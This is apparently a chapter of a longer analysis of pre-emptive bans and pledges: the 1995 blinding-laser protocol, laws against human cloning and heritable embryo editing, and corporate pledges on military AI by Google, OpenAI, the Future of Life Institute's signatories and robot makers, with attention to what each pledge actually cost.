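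*México busca impedir que IA decida uso de armas de destrucción masiva* (Luna, 2026) reports that Mexico was still pressing in November 2026 for an international initiative to keep AI from deciding on the use of weapons of mass destruction. At a UN conference on 4 December, the 75 countries that have committed to abolishing nuclear weapons, none of which has any, called on all nuclear-armed states to keep those weapons under human control. The nine states that have nuclear weapons, or are believed to, boycotted the conference, according to *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use* (Lederer, 2026).

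## The 1995 ban on blinding laser weapons

In October 1995 a conference in Vienna adopted a ban on laser weapons designed to blind people permanently. The US Army had signed a production contract for one six weeks earlier, and a Chinese company was already advertising another. Unlike with the Seabed Treaty, somebody therefore had something to give up. Campaigners cite the ban as proof that governments can outlaw a weapon before anyone uses it, and people sometimes mistake it for a ban on a weapon that nobody had.

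### What armies were building

American firms began work on blinding laser weapons in the mid-1970s. *Blinding Laser Weapons* (Peters 1996) estimates that by 1995 the United States had spent more than $400 million on them without fully fielding a single system. Peters was a consultant to the arms division of Human Rights Watch, a campaigning group. In May 1995 the group identified ten American programmes, at least five of which had reached the prototype stage. Work on two earlier systems, for tanks and helicopters, had ended in 1983 and 1986.

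The most advanced was the Laser Countermeasure System (LCMS), which fitted on an M16 rifle. A contract of 31 August 1995 covered fifty working units and twenty-five low-power training units for $16.8 million. The Army planned to buy about 2,500 in all, for $275 million. Doswald-Beck (1996), a lawyer at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) who drew on her own experience of the negotiations, notes in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* that the LCMS could blind a person permanently at up to a kilometre. Its Chinese counterpart, the ZM-87, appeared at an arms fair in South-East Asia in spring 1995.

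| System | Maker | Type | Position in 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LCMS | Lockheed Sanders | Rifle-mounted | In production from 31 August, cancelled 5 October |
| Stingray | Martin Marietta | Vehicle-mounted | Prototypes went to the Gulf War, unused |
| Outrider | Martin Marietta | Vehicle-mounted, based on Stingray | Prototype |
| Dazer | Allied-Signal | Hand-held | Prototypes went to the Gulf War, unused |
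| Cobra | McDonnell-Douglas | Portable | Prototype |
| ZM-87 | Norinco (China) | Tripod-mounted | On offer; apparently off the market by mid-1996 |

Officially, the LCMS was for finding and jamming enemy sights and sensors. In March 1995 the Pentagon told a congressman that it neither had nor was developing lasers "designed or intended primarily to permanently blind enemy combatants". By that description, a ban would not have constrained the United States, even though the Army was months from buying a weapon that could burn out retinas. Norinco's sales leaflet, by contrast, openly listed the ability to "injure or dizzy" an enemy's eyes among the ZM-87's major applications. A statement that nobody plans a forbidden use is therefore weak evidence when the same equipment can also be described as having a permitted use.

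### From the first Swedish proposals to Vienna

Sweden first proposed a ban in 1973, according to *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* (Arkin, 1995). In 1986 it joined Switzerland in asking an international Red Cross conference to declare that using lasers against people was illegal. A few states interested in the weapons objected, and most of the others thought such weapons were science fiction. Sweden raised the matter without success at the UN General Assembly that year and the next, and at two UN disarmament meetings in 1988.

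In September 1988 the US Army's chief lawyer, Hugh Overholt, signed an opinion that blinding enemy soldiers with lasers was lawful (ICRC, *United States, Memorandum of Law*, 1988). He reasoned that soldiers may lawfully be killed, and that bullets and shell fragments blind people too. He thought it would be absurd if a range-finder aimed at a tank could lawfully blind the men riding on it but a laser could not lawfully blind a soldier walking ten metres away. He also used the rejection of the Swedish proposals as evidence, arguing that nobody would need a new rule if blinding with lasers were already illegal. A country that proposes a ban and loses may therefore leave the law looking more permissive than before.

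The ICRC then held four expert meetings between 1989 and 1991. The first surveyed the technology and the law, and the second studied how lasers damage the eye. The third compared blindness with other war injuries, because opponents of a ban kept saying that it was better to be blinded than killed. At the fourth were 37 officials from 22 countries, attending in a personal capacity. They disagreed about whether existing law forbade blinding with lasers, but most wanted a specific treaty rule. The experts also expected the weapons to spread quickly, since they would be light and, once mass-produced, about as cheap as rifles.

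The obvious place for a rule on blinding lasers was the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty to which states can add protocols on particular weapons. Its members were planning a review conference on landmines, and Sweden pressed them to address lasers there too. By January 1995, twenty-five countries supported a laser protocol, and only the United States opposed having one at all. In February, President Bill Clinton wrote to three members of Congress that a laser protocol would distract from landmines.

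American policy changed over the summer. Norinco's leaflet had made it harder to dismiss the weapon as a distant prospect, and Human Rights Watch publicized the LCMS just before the Army ordered it. At the end of July, 51 members of Congress asked the defence secretary, William Perry, to prohibit deliberate blinding. On 1 September, the day after the Army signed its contract, Perry announced that the Pentagon prohibited using lasers "specifically designed to cause permanent blindness" and would support a treaty. One of his deputies, Jan Lodal, said that blinding made many people uncomfortable and that there were "no ascertainable military requirements" for it.

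The Pentagon cancelled the LCMS on 5 October, the day negotiators in Vienna settled the protocol's wording. The conference adopted the protocol on 13 October, and it came into force on 30 July 1998.

The legal obligation cannot have caused the cancellation, which came almost three years before the protocol bound anyone. As with von Stein's IMF members, most of the change came before the promise took effect. But the prospect of the treaty probably contributed. Perry had to give his delegation a position by late September, and the campaign had made the old one embarrassing. Another reason was that the Pentagon's leaders wanted the weapon much less than the Army's infantry branch did. In the decision rule's notation, the gain *g* was positive for the officers who ran the programme and close to zero for the people who could cancel it.

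### What the protocol forbids and permits

States may not use lasers specifically designed to permanently blind the naked eye, or an eye behind glasses or contact lenses, and may not transfer such weapons to anyone. The ban applies even if blinding is only one of a weapon's combat functions. The ICRC pressed for that clarification because France had taken "specifically" to mean "exclusively", which would have exempted any weapon with a second purpose.

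The ban still allows armies to use lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, and a soldier whose range-finder accidentally blinds someone has not broken it. It also allows dazzlers, which are lasers meant to blind people only temporarily. States must take "all feasible precautions" against permanent blindness, including training. They may still develop, make and stockpile the forbidden weapons. Ten states wanted to ban production, but four objected that this would require inspections, which there was no time to negotiate.

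Many delegations preferred a plain ban on blinding as a method of warfare. Britain and the United States refused, fearing that their soldiers would face war-crimes charges over accidents. The German delegation replied that the negotiators should worry about the victims of blinding instead. The dispute was about lasers already in daily use, for which *g* was high, and the British and American position prevailed. The drafters protected what the leading military powers meant to keep, just as the Seabed Treaty's drafters had protected listening devices.

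The ban's largest gap is that it does not cover blinding as a side effect of using lasers "against optical equipment". This exception makes sense when the target is an electronic sensor. But a laser aimed at binoculars passes through them into the user's eyes without damaging the binoculars. Doswald-Beck argues that such an injury is direct and so cannot count as a side effect. Arkin reads the text more literally and concludes that it protects only the naked eye.

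Under a literal reading of the protocol, the Army could have defended the LCMS as a lawful weapon against optics. Perry cancelled it anyway, so the United States may have given up more than the protocol required. The cancellation is better evidence of restraint than compliance alone would be, although it cost little money by Pentagon standards.

Army lawyers soon made another attempt to get around a ban by reinterpreting it. Their memorandum of 1 November 1995 concluded that the conference had meant to ban only the mass blinding of troops, so blinding an individual soldier remained legal. Two of the ban's supporters in Congress, Patrick Leahy and Lane Evans, complained to Perry. In May 1996 he rejected the memorandum and added that the Pentagon had "no intent to spend money developing weapons we are prohibited from using". The ban's loose wording had allowed the lawyers' interpretation, and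 it took complaints from politicians who remembered the negotiations to get it rejected.

### What three decades of non-use can show

Two 2015 publications agreed on the protocol's record but disagreed about whether it was a good precedent. Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption* suggested that the stigma of a ban may have helped to keep blinding lasers out of production and war, even among states that had not joined. Crootof (2015), in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, called the protocol by far the most successful ban on a new type of weapon. She wrote that no signatory had ever violated it and that no state had used permanently blinding lasers in armed conflict.

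Militaries made little use of blinding lasers even before the ban. American troops took Stingray and Dazer prototypes to the Gulf War in 1991 but did not use them. In Somalia in early 1995, the American commander, Anthony Zinni, refused to let his troops use experimental lasers even for dazzling. The closest thing to a deployed blinding laser was a "dazzle sight" that Britain put on warships in the early 1980s and later withdrew. Because commanders were already reluctant to use these weapons, their continued reluctance after 1995 is weak evidence that the protocol had an effect.

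A breach would also be hard to prove. The beam is silent and can be invisible, and the protocol does not provide for inspections. Austria proposed a duty to consult about suspected problems, but the negotiators ran out of time. The ban depends on what a weapon's designers intended, so showing that a laser blinded a soldier is not enough to establish a violation. Doswald-Beck notes that any laser able to blind temporarily at one distance will blind permanently at a shorter one, so a state could keep a blinding weapon and call it a dazzler, a laser meant to blind only temporarily.

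American officials complained in the 1980s that Soviet ships had aimed lasers at people, and governments have made similar accusations since the ban. In 2018 the United States said that Chinese lasers had caused minor eye injuries to two American airmen near Djibouti. In 2023 the Philippines said that a Chinese coast guard ship had temporarily blinded some of its sailors. China denied wrongdoing in both cases. Even if true, these two accusations would not establish a breach, because neither incident took place in an armed conflict or involved a claim of permanent blindness. They do suggest that armed forces still find it useful to point lasers at people's eyes, and that they have moved towards uses the protocol does not prohibit.

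The record of non-use is consistent with an effective ban, but the events of 1995 and 1996 are better evidence of one. The United States was about to buy the weapon but stopped when public pressure and a diplomatic deadline made it harder to go ahead. It then rejected a legal argument that would have let it resume.

### A precedent for autonomous weapons?

Human Rights Watch wanted governments to ban autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention, as they had banned blinding lasers. It found the same worries in both debates, including revulsion at the weapon, danger to civilians and the likelihood that it would spread to terrorists and abusive governments. It answered the objection that a ban would hold back useful technology by pointing out that the 1995 ban had not held back useful lasers, such as those that guide bombs or correct eyesight. The group conceded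 that autonomous weapons might transform warfare, while blinding lasers would not have, but saw this as a reason to ban autonomous weapons sooner.

Crootof thinks the same difference will lead states to refuse a ban on autonomous weapons. She lists twelve conditions that make a weapons ban more likely to succeed, and blinding lasers met many of them. Their effects were well understood, the ban was narrow, and dazzlers could often do the same job. Autonomous weapons, by contrast, can react faster than people and go where people could not survive, and armies already use some of them. States also disagree about which existing systems a ban would cover. She thinks only one of the twelve conditions, pressure from campaigners, clearly favours a ban.

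Her list is not decisive, because blinding lasers would have done poorly on parts of it in early 1995. Violations were hard to identify, and the country with the largest known programme opposed any treaty. But she is right about the condition that probably matters most. The Pentagon could give up the LCMS because its leaders saw no need for it and had other ways to fight. Bad publicity was enough to stop a $275 million rifle attachment, but it may do little to stop weapons that armies expect to decide battles. Human Rights Watch argues that a ban on autonomous weapons would be more valuable, but it could also be much harder to get.

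In 2015 Human Rights Watch asked for negotiations on an autonomous weapons treaty to start after the convention's December 2016 review conference. They had not started when the 2026 review conference closed on 21 November. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms and Russia maintained that existing law was sufficient, and that their opposition was enough to block a mandate under the convention's consensus rule. Stop Killer Robots' own tally, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, counts a majority of states in favour of a treaty. The ICRC (2026) regretted the outcome. A group of government experts will instead draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will then decide whether to make it legally binding.

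## Bans on human cloning and on editing embryos

During the 1990s a number of governments outlawed making a baby by cloning, which copies the genes of an existing person, or by editing an embryo's genes in a way that its descendants would inherit. Almost no scientist or firm was pursuing either at the time. No reputable laboratory has since tried to make a baby by cloning. Since 2025, several American start-ups have said they want to make babies from edited embryos, so there are now firms that want to do what the editing ban forbids, which was never true of the ban on seabed missiles.

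### Cloning after Dolly the sheep

In February 1997, scientists at the Roslin Institute near Edinburgh announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult's udder cell. She was the only lamb to come from 277 attempts. Within weeks President Bill Clinton barred federal money for cloning people and asked private laboratories to hold off. Nineteen European states signed a protocol against human cloning on the day it opened for signature in January 1998. Japan made human cloning a crime in 2000, with up to ten years in prison. When a British judge ruled in November 2001 that the country's embryo law did not cover cloned embryos, Parliament passed a ban in under three weeks.

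Nearly every government opposed cloning babies, yet the United Nations could not agree on a treaty. France and Germany proposed one in 2001 that covered only reproductive cloning. The United States, Costa Rica and others insisted on also banning the cloning of embryos for research, which some scientists hoped would yield stem cells matched to patients. In March 2005 the General Assembly settled for a non-binding declaration against all human cloning "incompatible with human dignity", by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions. The same dispute blocked a ban in Congress. The House passed bans on both kinds of cloning in 2001 and 2003, but the Senate passed neither, and the United States still has no federal statute against cloning a baby. A ban that constrains nobody's plans is easy to pass by itself, but here its supporters tied it to a ban that would have constrained researchers.

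The people who claimed to have defied the bans had little credibility. Clonaid, a company linked to a sect that believes aliens created humanity, announced the birth of a cloned girl in December 2002 but never let outsiders test her DNA.

Biology explains most of this restraint. In 2018, Chinese scientists reported the first monkeys cloned by the method used for Dolly the sheep. They had placed 79 embryos in 21 surrogate mothers to get two live infants, and no doctor could defend those odds with women and children. Few people would gain much from cloning either, since couples who cannot conceive already have IVF and donated eggs or sperm. Places without a ban, including most American states, had no cloned births either, although the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has said since 1998 that anyone attempting to clone a human would need its permission. The comparison isn't perfect, because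 a scientist who cloned a baby in a country with no ban would still lose colleagues and funding elsewhere, but the law probably explains only a small part of the restraint.

### Two early rules on embryo editing

Article 13 of the Council of Europe's 1997 convention on biomedicine, known as the Oviedo Convention, allows doctors to alter a person's genome only to prevent, diagnose or treat disease, and only if they do not aim to change the genome of any descendants. Nobody had a practical way to edit an embryo at the time, and the gene-editing tool CRISPR arrived fifteen years later. About thirty states have ratified the convention. Britain and Germany never signed it, but their own laws forbid starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo.

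The American rule is a rider, a short clause that Congress attaches to the yearly bill funding the FDA. It dates from December 2015, eight months after Chinese scientists reported using CRISPR on human embryos that could not have developed into babies. A company that wants to test a new drug or biological product on people must first apply to the FDA, and it may begin the trial thirty days after the agency receives the application unless the agency objects. Reardon (2015) reported in *US Congress Moves to Block Human-Embryo Editing* that the first House version would have stopped the FDA from spending money to evaluate applications involving edited embryos. That could have backfired by letting trials begin after thirty days, because the FDA could not have objected to applications it was unable to evaluate.

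The later wording closes this gap. The version for fiscal 2026, printed in the Congressional Record's *Volume 171, Number 191* (2025), forbids the FDA from acknowledging any such application and says the application "shall be deemed to have not been received". The thirty-day period therefore never starts, and a clinic that went ahead would be running an unauthorised trial.

The rider lapses unless Congress renews it each year. In 2019 a House subcommittee left it out, and the full committee restored it by voice vote, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers put funding ban on human embryo gene editing research* (2019). Sanford Bishop, who had removed it, accepted it as a safeguard until the committees responsible for health policy wrote something better, which they still haven't done.

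### He Jiankui

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A court later disclosed that a third gene-edited child had been born.

In 2003 China's health ministry forbade fertility clinics to alter the genes of embryos for reproduction, and separate guidelines barred researchers from implanting embryos used in experiments, but neither document carried criminal penalties. In December 2019 the court convicted He Jiankui and two colleagues of practising medicine illegally, because none of them had a doctor's licence, and found that they had forged ethics papers. He was sentenced to three years in prison and fined three million yuan (about $430,000, according to Scientific American). A licensed doctor who had done the same thing might have been harder to prosecute.

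China then added the missing law to its criminal code. The amendment, in force since March 2021, bans implanting "genetically edited or cloned human embryos" in people or animals, according to BioEdge's *New Chinese law bans alteration of human genome*. The maximum sentence is seven years.

China's 2003 rules did not stop He Jiankui, the first person known to have been tempted to break them. He expected acclaim, and on paper he risked little. Others learned from his prison term that the real risk was greater. In 2019 a Russian biologist, Denis Rebrikov, said he wanted to edit embryos for deaf couples, but he did not go ahead after the health ministry called the idea premature.

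### The start-ups

Aleksei Mikhalchenko, who spent six years on embryo editing and now works for a biotech company, says there "was no indication that people want to pursue it" in clinics until several companies appeared in 2025. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026), which quotes him, reports that newer tools had made it possible to rewrite DNA without cutting both strands, which leaves fewer ways for the cell's repair process to go wrong. Wealthy technology investors had also taken an interest.

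| Company | Money | Where it planned or considered working | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive (San Francisco) | Almost $30 million | United Arab Emirates | Doing research; says no birth until it has shown safety |
| Manhattan Genomics (New York) | Not disclosed | United States, after a change in the rider | Stopped work at the end of 2025 |
| Origin Genomics (New York) | Not disclosed | United States only | Launched March 2026; research only |
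| Bootstrap Bio (California) | Seeking investors in June 2025 | Honduras, for trials on adults | Closed in late 2025 |

Preventive has the most money. Its reported backers include Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, and, according to KTVU's *Bay Area scientist launches new company with sights on gene-edited babies*, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. In KQED's *Bay Area Startups Want to Make Genetically Engineered Babies*, the Wall Street Journal reporter Katherine Long says the company is trying to get round the American ban by exploring other jurisdictions, possibly the Emirates, where she says embryo editing is legal. She also says executives spoke privately of a couple willing to take part, which the founder, Lucas Harrington, called inaccurate.

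Cathy Tie, a biotech entrepreneur, founded both New York companies. NPR (2025) reported that her earlier company became the first to announce publicly, in August 2025, that it would try to make gene-edited babies. It campaigned to revise the rider. The Center for Genetics and Society, which campaigns against embryo editing, says in *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup* that Tie now hopes to use state "Right to Try" laws, which give patients access to experimental treatments, to get around the federal ban. Her second company, Origin Genomics, promises to obey federal and state rules.

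The rider therefore seems to have affected the companies' plans. One looked at working in another country, and another lobbied against the rider. Ben Hurlbut, who studies science policy at Arizona State University, told Undark that the rider had "held a line" and allowed more time for debate.

There is less evidence that the ban has prevented a birth. No company is known to have started a pregnancy with an edited embryo anywhere, including in countries that allow it. The technique isn't ready, because CRISPR often edits some of an embryo's cells and misses others, and a clinic can safely remove only a few cells to check. Paula Amato, a fertility specialist who advises Preventive, said in June 2025 that clinical use was three to five years away. Manhattan Genomics and Bootstrap Bio closed because of financial problems and internal conflict, according to a WIRED report excerpted by the Center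 for Genetics and Society. The ban may have deterred their investors, although it did not deter Preventive's.

Unlike a treaty with wide membership, a national ban can be avoided by moving abroad. For a firm able to move, *c* in the decision rule can therefore be no higher than the cost of moving. Max Berry, a co-founder of another biotech company, Nucleostream, told a 2025 meeting in Berkeley that with enough money someone could "probably get this done" in another country within 12 to 24 months.

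A private restriction may be harder to avoid by moving abroad. The Broad Institute in Massachusetts, which licenses the two leading new editing methods, told Undark that its written licences prohibit any use to modify the human germline, the cells that pass genes to descendants. A company that needs the licence cannot escape this term by moving to another country where the patents apply.

### Calls for a moratorium, and new law in 2026

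In May 2025 three organisations that represent gene-therapy companies and scientists called for a ten-year worldwide ban on heritable editing. They cited safety, the lack of medical need and the social risks, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *The tech billionaires and rogue scientists moving to commercialize CRISPR babies*. Most of their members treat patients who have already been born, so a ban would not restrict their work and might spare them a scandal. This makes the industry's support less impressive, though the advice may still be right. The organisations also estimated that the necessary safety research would take much more than a decade. If so, even a careful company would lose little by accepting a ten-year ban.

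On 17 July 2026, Japan's parliament banned implanting edited embryos in people or animals, with penalties of up to ten years in prison, a fine of up to 10 million yen, or both (Jiji Press, *Japan Enacts Bill to Regulate Gene-Edited “Designer Babies”*, 2026). The maximum penalties match those in Japan's 2000 law on cloning. Earlier guidelines already barred implantation but carried no penalties (Kyodo News, *Japan eyes legal ban, penalties on implanting gene-edited human embryos*, 2025). An expert panel had called for discussions on a law in 2019, after gene-edited babies were born in China. Japan passed no law then because nobody was using the technique in clinics, but the government reopened the question as the research advanced (Jiji Press, *Japan Eyes Ban on Gene-Edited Babies*, 2025). The guidelines seem to have been a stepping stone to the law, though parliament might have passed it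 without them because the chance that someone would try implantation was growing.

South Africa's research ethics council withdrew a section on heritable editing from its 2024 guidelines after critics asked for wider consultation, which began in October 2026, according to Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026).

The US fiscal 2027 bill that passed on 4 June 2026 keeps the rider (Newberger, Koblitz and colleagues, 2026, *Riders on the Storm Part 1*). Some observers had expected the Trump administration's preference for deregulation to weaken it.

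### The cost to useful research

Nita Lowey, who chaired the House committee that restored the rider in 2019, complained that it "amounted to a blanket denial" of applications regardless of merit. Debbie Wasserman Schultz, a congresswoman who carries a mutation that raises the risk of breast cancer, told the same committee that editing might one day remove the mutation from her family. Her example is weakened because a parent with one faulty copy of a gene passes it to about half of the embryos, and clinics can already test embryos and implant one without it.

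Editing offers something new mainly to couples whose embryos would all inherit a disease. Undark cites a 2019 analysis of 19 single-gene disorders, which found that such couples would account for fewer than a dozen births a year in the United States. Sub-Saharan Africa may have thousands of these couples because of sickle cell disease. At the Berkeley meeting, Berry concluded that the market for editing was enhancement, and his slide read "Germline Genetic Modification is Only for Enhancement".

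The rider has not stopped laboratory work, which seldom needs FDA permission. A team led by Dieter Egli at Columbia University has used base editing, one of the newer methods, on human embryos without implanting them (*Recent advances in human embryo gene editing raise more questions*, Irish Times, 2026). A separate federal rule against funding research that harms embryos probably hinders such studies more than the rider does, because it leaves them dependent on private money.

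The objection is much stronger for mitochondrial replacement. Mitochondria, which supply cells with energy, carry a little of their own DNA, through which mothers can pass on severe diseases. Doctors can move the parents' main DNA into a donor's egg with healthy mitochondria, so the child inherits a small amount of DNA from a third person. Some American doctors already wanted to offer this when Congress adopted the rider, so it constrained them from the start. In 2016 an expert panel commissioned by the FDA concluded that cautious trials could be ethical, starting with male embryos because men do not pass on their mitochondria. The rider kept the agency from considering any. Britain legalised the procedure in 2015, and doctors in Newcastle reported in July 2025 that eight children had been born through it. Origin Genomics says it will offer the treatment in the United States only if legislators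 authorise it.

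## Google's weapons pledge and others like it

A company can drop its own pledge more easily than a government can leave a treaty, because it needs nobody's consent and doesn't have to give notice. Google promised in June 2018 not to build AI for weapons and deleted the promise in February 2025. OpenAI also dropped a ban on military uses, but two groups of signatories have left similar promises in place.

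### Project Maven and the list of 2018

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, partly to help find targets, and Google supplied some of the technology. More than 4,000 employees signed a letter asking the company to stop, according to Digital Trends. Kelleher (2018) reported in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* that dozens resigned in May 2018. Google said it would not renew the contract, and on 7 June its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published AI principles.

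Google's AI principles listed applications that the company would not pursue. The list included weapons and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or directly facilitate injury. It also included surveillance that violates international norms. Google added that it would keep working with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue.

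Google said it was not developing AI for weapons, and it had already decided to leave Maven, so by its own account the weapons clause ruled out nothing it planned to do. The clause might have allowed even Maven, since software that labels objects in a video doesn't have injury as its principal purpose. It also allowed general-purpose products that a soldier might use, such as cloud storage. Pichai did not explain how anyone would hold Google to the principles, as CBS News noted in *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance*, and Google said in the principles that it was willing to adapt them over time.

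### What the pledge cost while it stood

In October 2018 Google pulled out of the competition for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion over ten years. Google said it withdrew because it "couldn't be assured" that the work would align with its AI principles and because parts of the work were beyond its government certifications, according to Fox Business's *Google pulls out of race for billion dollar Pentagon defense contract*. Firstpost reported that Google had provisional certification for data of "moderate" sensitivity, while Amazon and Microsoft had higher clearances. Google also said it would have bid for parts of the contract if the Pentagon had not wanted a single supplier, according to Android Central's *Google withdraws its bid for Pentagon's $10 billion cloud contract*.

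Google therefore gave up much less than $10 billion. If it had a 10 percent chance of winning and would have kept 20 percent of the revenue as profit (both figures are invented), it gave up an expected $200 million over a decade. It may also have preferred to withdraw citing its principles than to lose. Edwards (2018) reports that Aileen Black, a Google executive, said the company was still "heavily pursuing" Pentagon work open to several cloud suppliers. The Pentagon cancelled JEDI in 2021 and a year later split its replacement, worth up to $9 billion, among Google and three rivals.

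The pledge did not stop Google from signing Project Nimbus in 2021, a $1.2 billion deal under which it and Amazon supply cloud services to the Israeli government. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reports that the contract bars both companies from shutting down their services or denying them to particular government bodies. If an Israeli agency had used the service for something on the 2018 list, Google would have had to choose between its pledge and a legally binding contract.

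In 2022, employees and Palestinian activists cited the AI principles when they demanded that Google leave Nimbus. The company replied that the project was for everyday work such as finance and healthcare and was "not directed to highly sensitive or classified workloads". In May 2024, about 200 employees of Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, signed a letter against military contracts. They made up about 5 percent of its staff, according to GZERO Media's *Deep conflict at DeepMind*. Google kept the Nimbus contract, which supplies AI tools to Israel's military and leading weapons manufacturers, according to Biddle (2026) in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*. The principles gave employees a published rule to cite, but citing it did not persuade Google to leave Nimbus.

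### The removal, and what Google has sold since

On 4 February 2025 Google deleted the list. Demis Hassabis, who then ran DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, wrote a blog post to accompany the new principles. They described a global competition for AI leadership, said democracies should lead, and called on companies and governments to build AI that "supports national security". The post did not mention the old promises, according to AFP's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025).

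The new text promises oversight and due diligence to keep work in line with what users want, Google's social responsibilities and "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights". *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2025) called this reference to human rights almost meaningless. Alex Turner, a DeepMind researcher who resigned in 2026, says Google now asks whether a project's benefits substantially outweigh its harms. The 2018 principles applied that test to harm in general but ruled out weapons whatever the benefits. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (2026), Turner adds that Hassabis still told staff the principles "haven't changed".

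Military work followed quickly. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Google and three other AI companies awards worth up to $200 million each for AI workflows to be used in national security missions (Albon, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*, 2025). That December it chose Google's Gemini models for GenAI.mil, a system for its roughly three million employees (Bloomberg, *Pentagon Picks Google AI Platform for Its Millions of Employees*, 2025). By June 2026 the system had 1.5 million daily users, according to Constantin (*The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*, 2026).

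On 27 April 2026 Google amended its Pentagon contract to allow classified work for "any lawful government purpose". The agreement says the technology is not meant for, and "should not be used for", mass surveillance within the United States or autonomous weapons that lack proper human oversight. Experts told Nolan that this wording puts no enforceable duty on the Pentagon (*Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, 2026). Google also agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, according to Axios (*Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*, 2026). A Google spokesperson said the company remained committed to the consensus that AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without proper oversight.

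Google has turned down some weapons work even without the pledge. In February 2026 it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones, although its entry had advanced. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) cites records seen by reporters that show Google held an internal ethics review before withdrawing. Google's official reason was a lack of resources.

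The April contract might even have been compatible with the 2018 wording, because injuring people is not Gemini's principal purpose. When Google deleted the list, it avoided that argument and signaled to the Pentagon that it was a willing supplier. Turner quotes a March 2026 New York Times report that some officials still hesitated to rely on Google because it had abandoned Maven eight years earlier.

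### OpenAI's ban on military uses

Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policies banned using its models for "military and warfare". The company then removed those words but kept a ban on using its services to develop weapons or harm people. It said it wanted to permit national security work that fitted its mission, and that it was already working on cybersecurity with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

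OpenAI had no known military business to give up when it adopted the ban, and it removed the ban once it had some. By the end of 2024 it was working with Anduril, a weapons company, on defences against drones, and in 2026 it agreed to supply models for classified use. According to Computer Weekly's *Google drops pledge not to develop AI weapons*, Anthropic and Meta also loosened their policies in 2024 to allow use by American defence and intelligence agencies. OpenAI therefore had little reason to fear losing customers to a stricter competitor.

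### The 2018 pledge on autonomous weapons

In July 2018 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning group, published a pledge on lethal autonomous weapons. Its signatories promised not to take part in or support developing, making, trading or using them. More than 160 companies and organisations and 2,400 individuals had signed by the launch, according to the Future of Life Institute (2018). DeepMind signed as an organisation, and the individual signatories included Hassabis, Elon Musk and Jeff Dean, who later became Google's chief scientist.

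The organisations that signed the Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* are mostly start-ups, research centres and academic societies, along with an order of Franciscan nuns. No major arms manufacturer signed. This is the selection effect again, and most signatories show no sign of a breach because they were never tempted to develop such weapons.

Leaders of large AI companies did face a situation that tested the pledge. Turner argues that anyone who stayed at Google after April 2026 was supporting autonomous weapons, because they were improving a model that the Pentagon could use without restriction. This is a broad reading of the pledge. There is no public evidence that Gemini has run such a weapon, and a DeepMind researcher told Nolan that today's language models are too large and slow to put on a drone. But the signatories at Google cannot easily check whether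 Gemini has been used this way, because the work is classified.

Musk's position is harder to defend. According to BGR's *Google Stopped Its Campaign To Build America's Next-Gen Drone Swarms*, his company xAI advanced in the drone contest that Google left, as did OpenAI and Palantir. Whether this breaks his promise depends on whether a person would choose the targets.

The pledge did give Turner a way to put pressure on Dean, whom he lobbied to oppose the Pentagon deal. Dean publicly reaffirmed his pledge and signed a court brief supporting Anthropic, which had refused similar terms. Dean left Google in August, after the deal, to found a company in which Google will invest, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Turner says Dean honoured the pledge by leaving but concedes that no public information links his departure to it.

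### The robot makers' letter of 2022

In October 2022 Boston Dynamics and five other robot makers promised not to weaponize their general-purpose robots or the software that runs them, and not to help others do so. They also said they would review customers' plans where possible. The other signatories were Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and the Chinese company Unitree.

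These companies had a little to give up. The American military had paid for much of Boston Dynamics' early research, and Clearpath sold robots to military researchers. But none of them was selling armed robots, and a video of a robot dog with a gun could frighten off their main customers, factories and warehouses. In the letter, the signatories also said they took no issue with existing technologies that governments use to defend themselves.

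Ghost Robotics, an American competitor that did not sign the letter, had let another firm mount a rifle on one of its robot dogs for a trade show in 2021. There was therefore demand for armed robots, yet there is no public evidence that any signatory has sold one since signing. This is weaker evidence that the letter constrained its signatories than it seems, because Ghost Robotics already sold mainly to armed forces and had fewer civilian customers to lose.

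A manufacturer also has limited control over a robot it has sold. In May 2024 Chinese state television showed soldiers exercising with a rifle-carrying robot dog that looked like one of Unitree's. Unitree said it did not sell to the military.

### How much did it cost to go back?

The two companies that reversed their policies paid very little for doing so.

| Decision | Staff protest | Departures | Lost customers |
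|---|---|---|---|
| Google works on Maven, 2018 (before the pledge) | Over 4,000 signatures | Dozens | None visible |
| OpenAI drops its military ban, January 2024 | No large protest | None prominent | None visible |
| Google drops its weapons pledge, February 2025 | No large protest | None prominent | None visible |
| Google signs the classified deal, April 2026 | About 1,000 signatures | At least four named employees | None visible |

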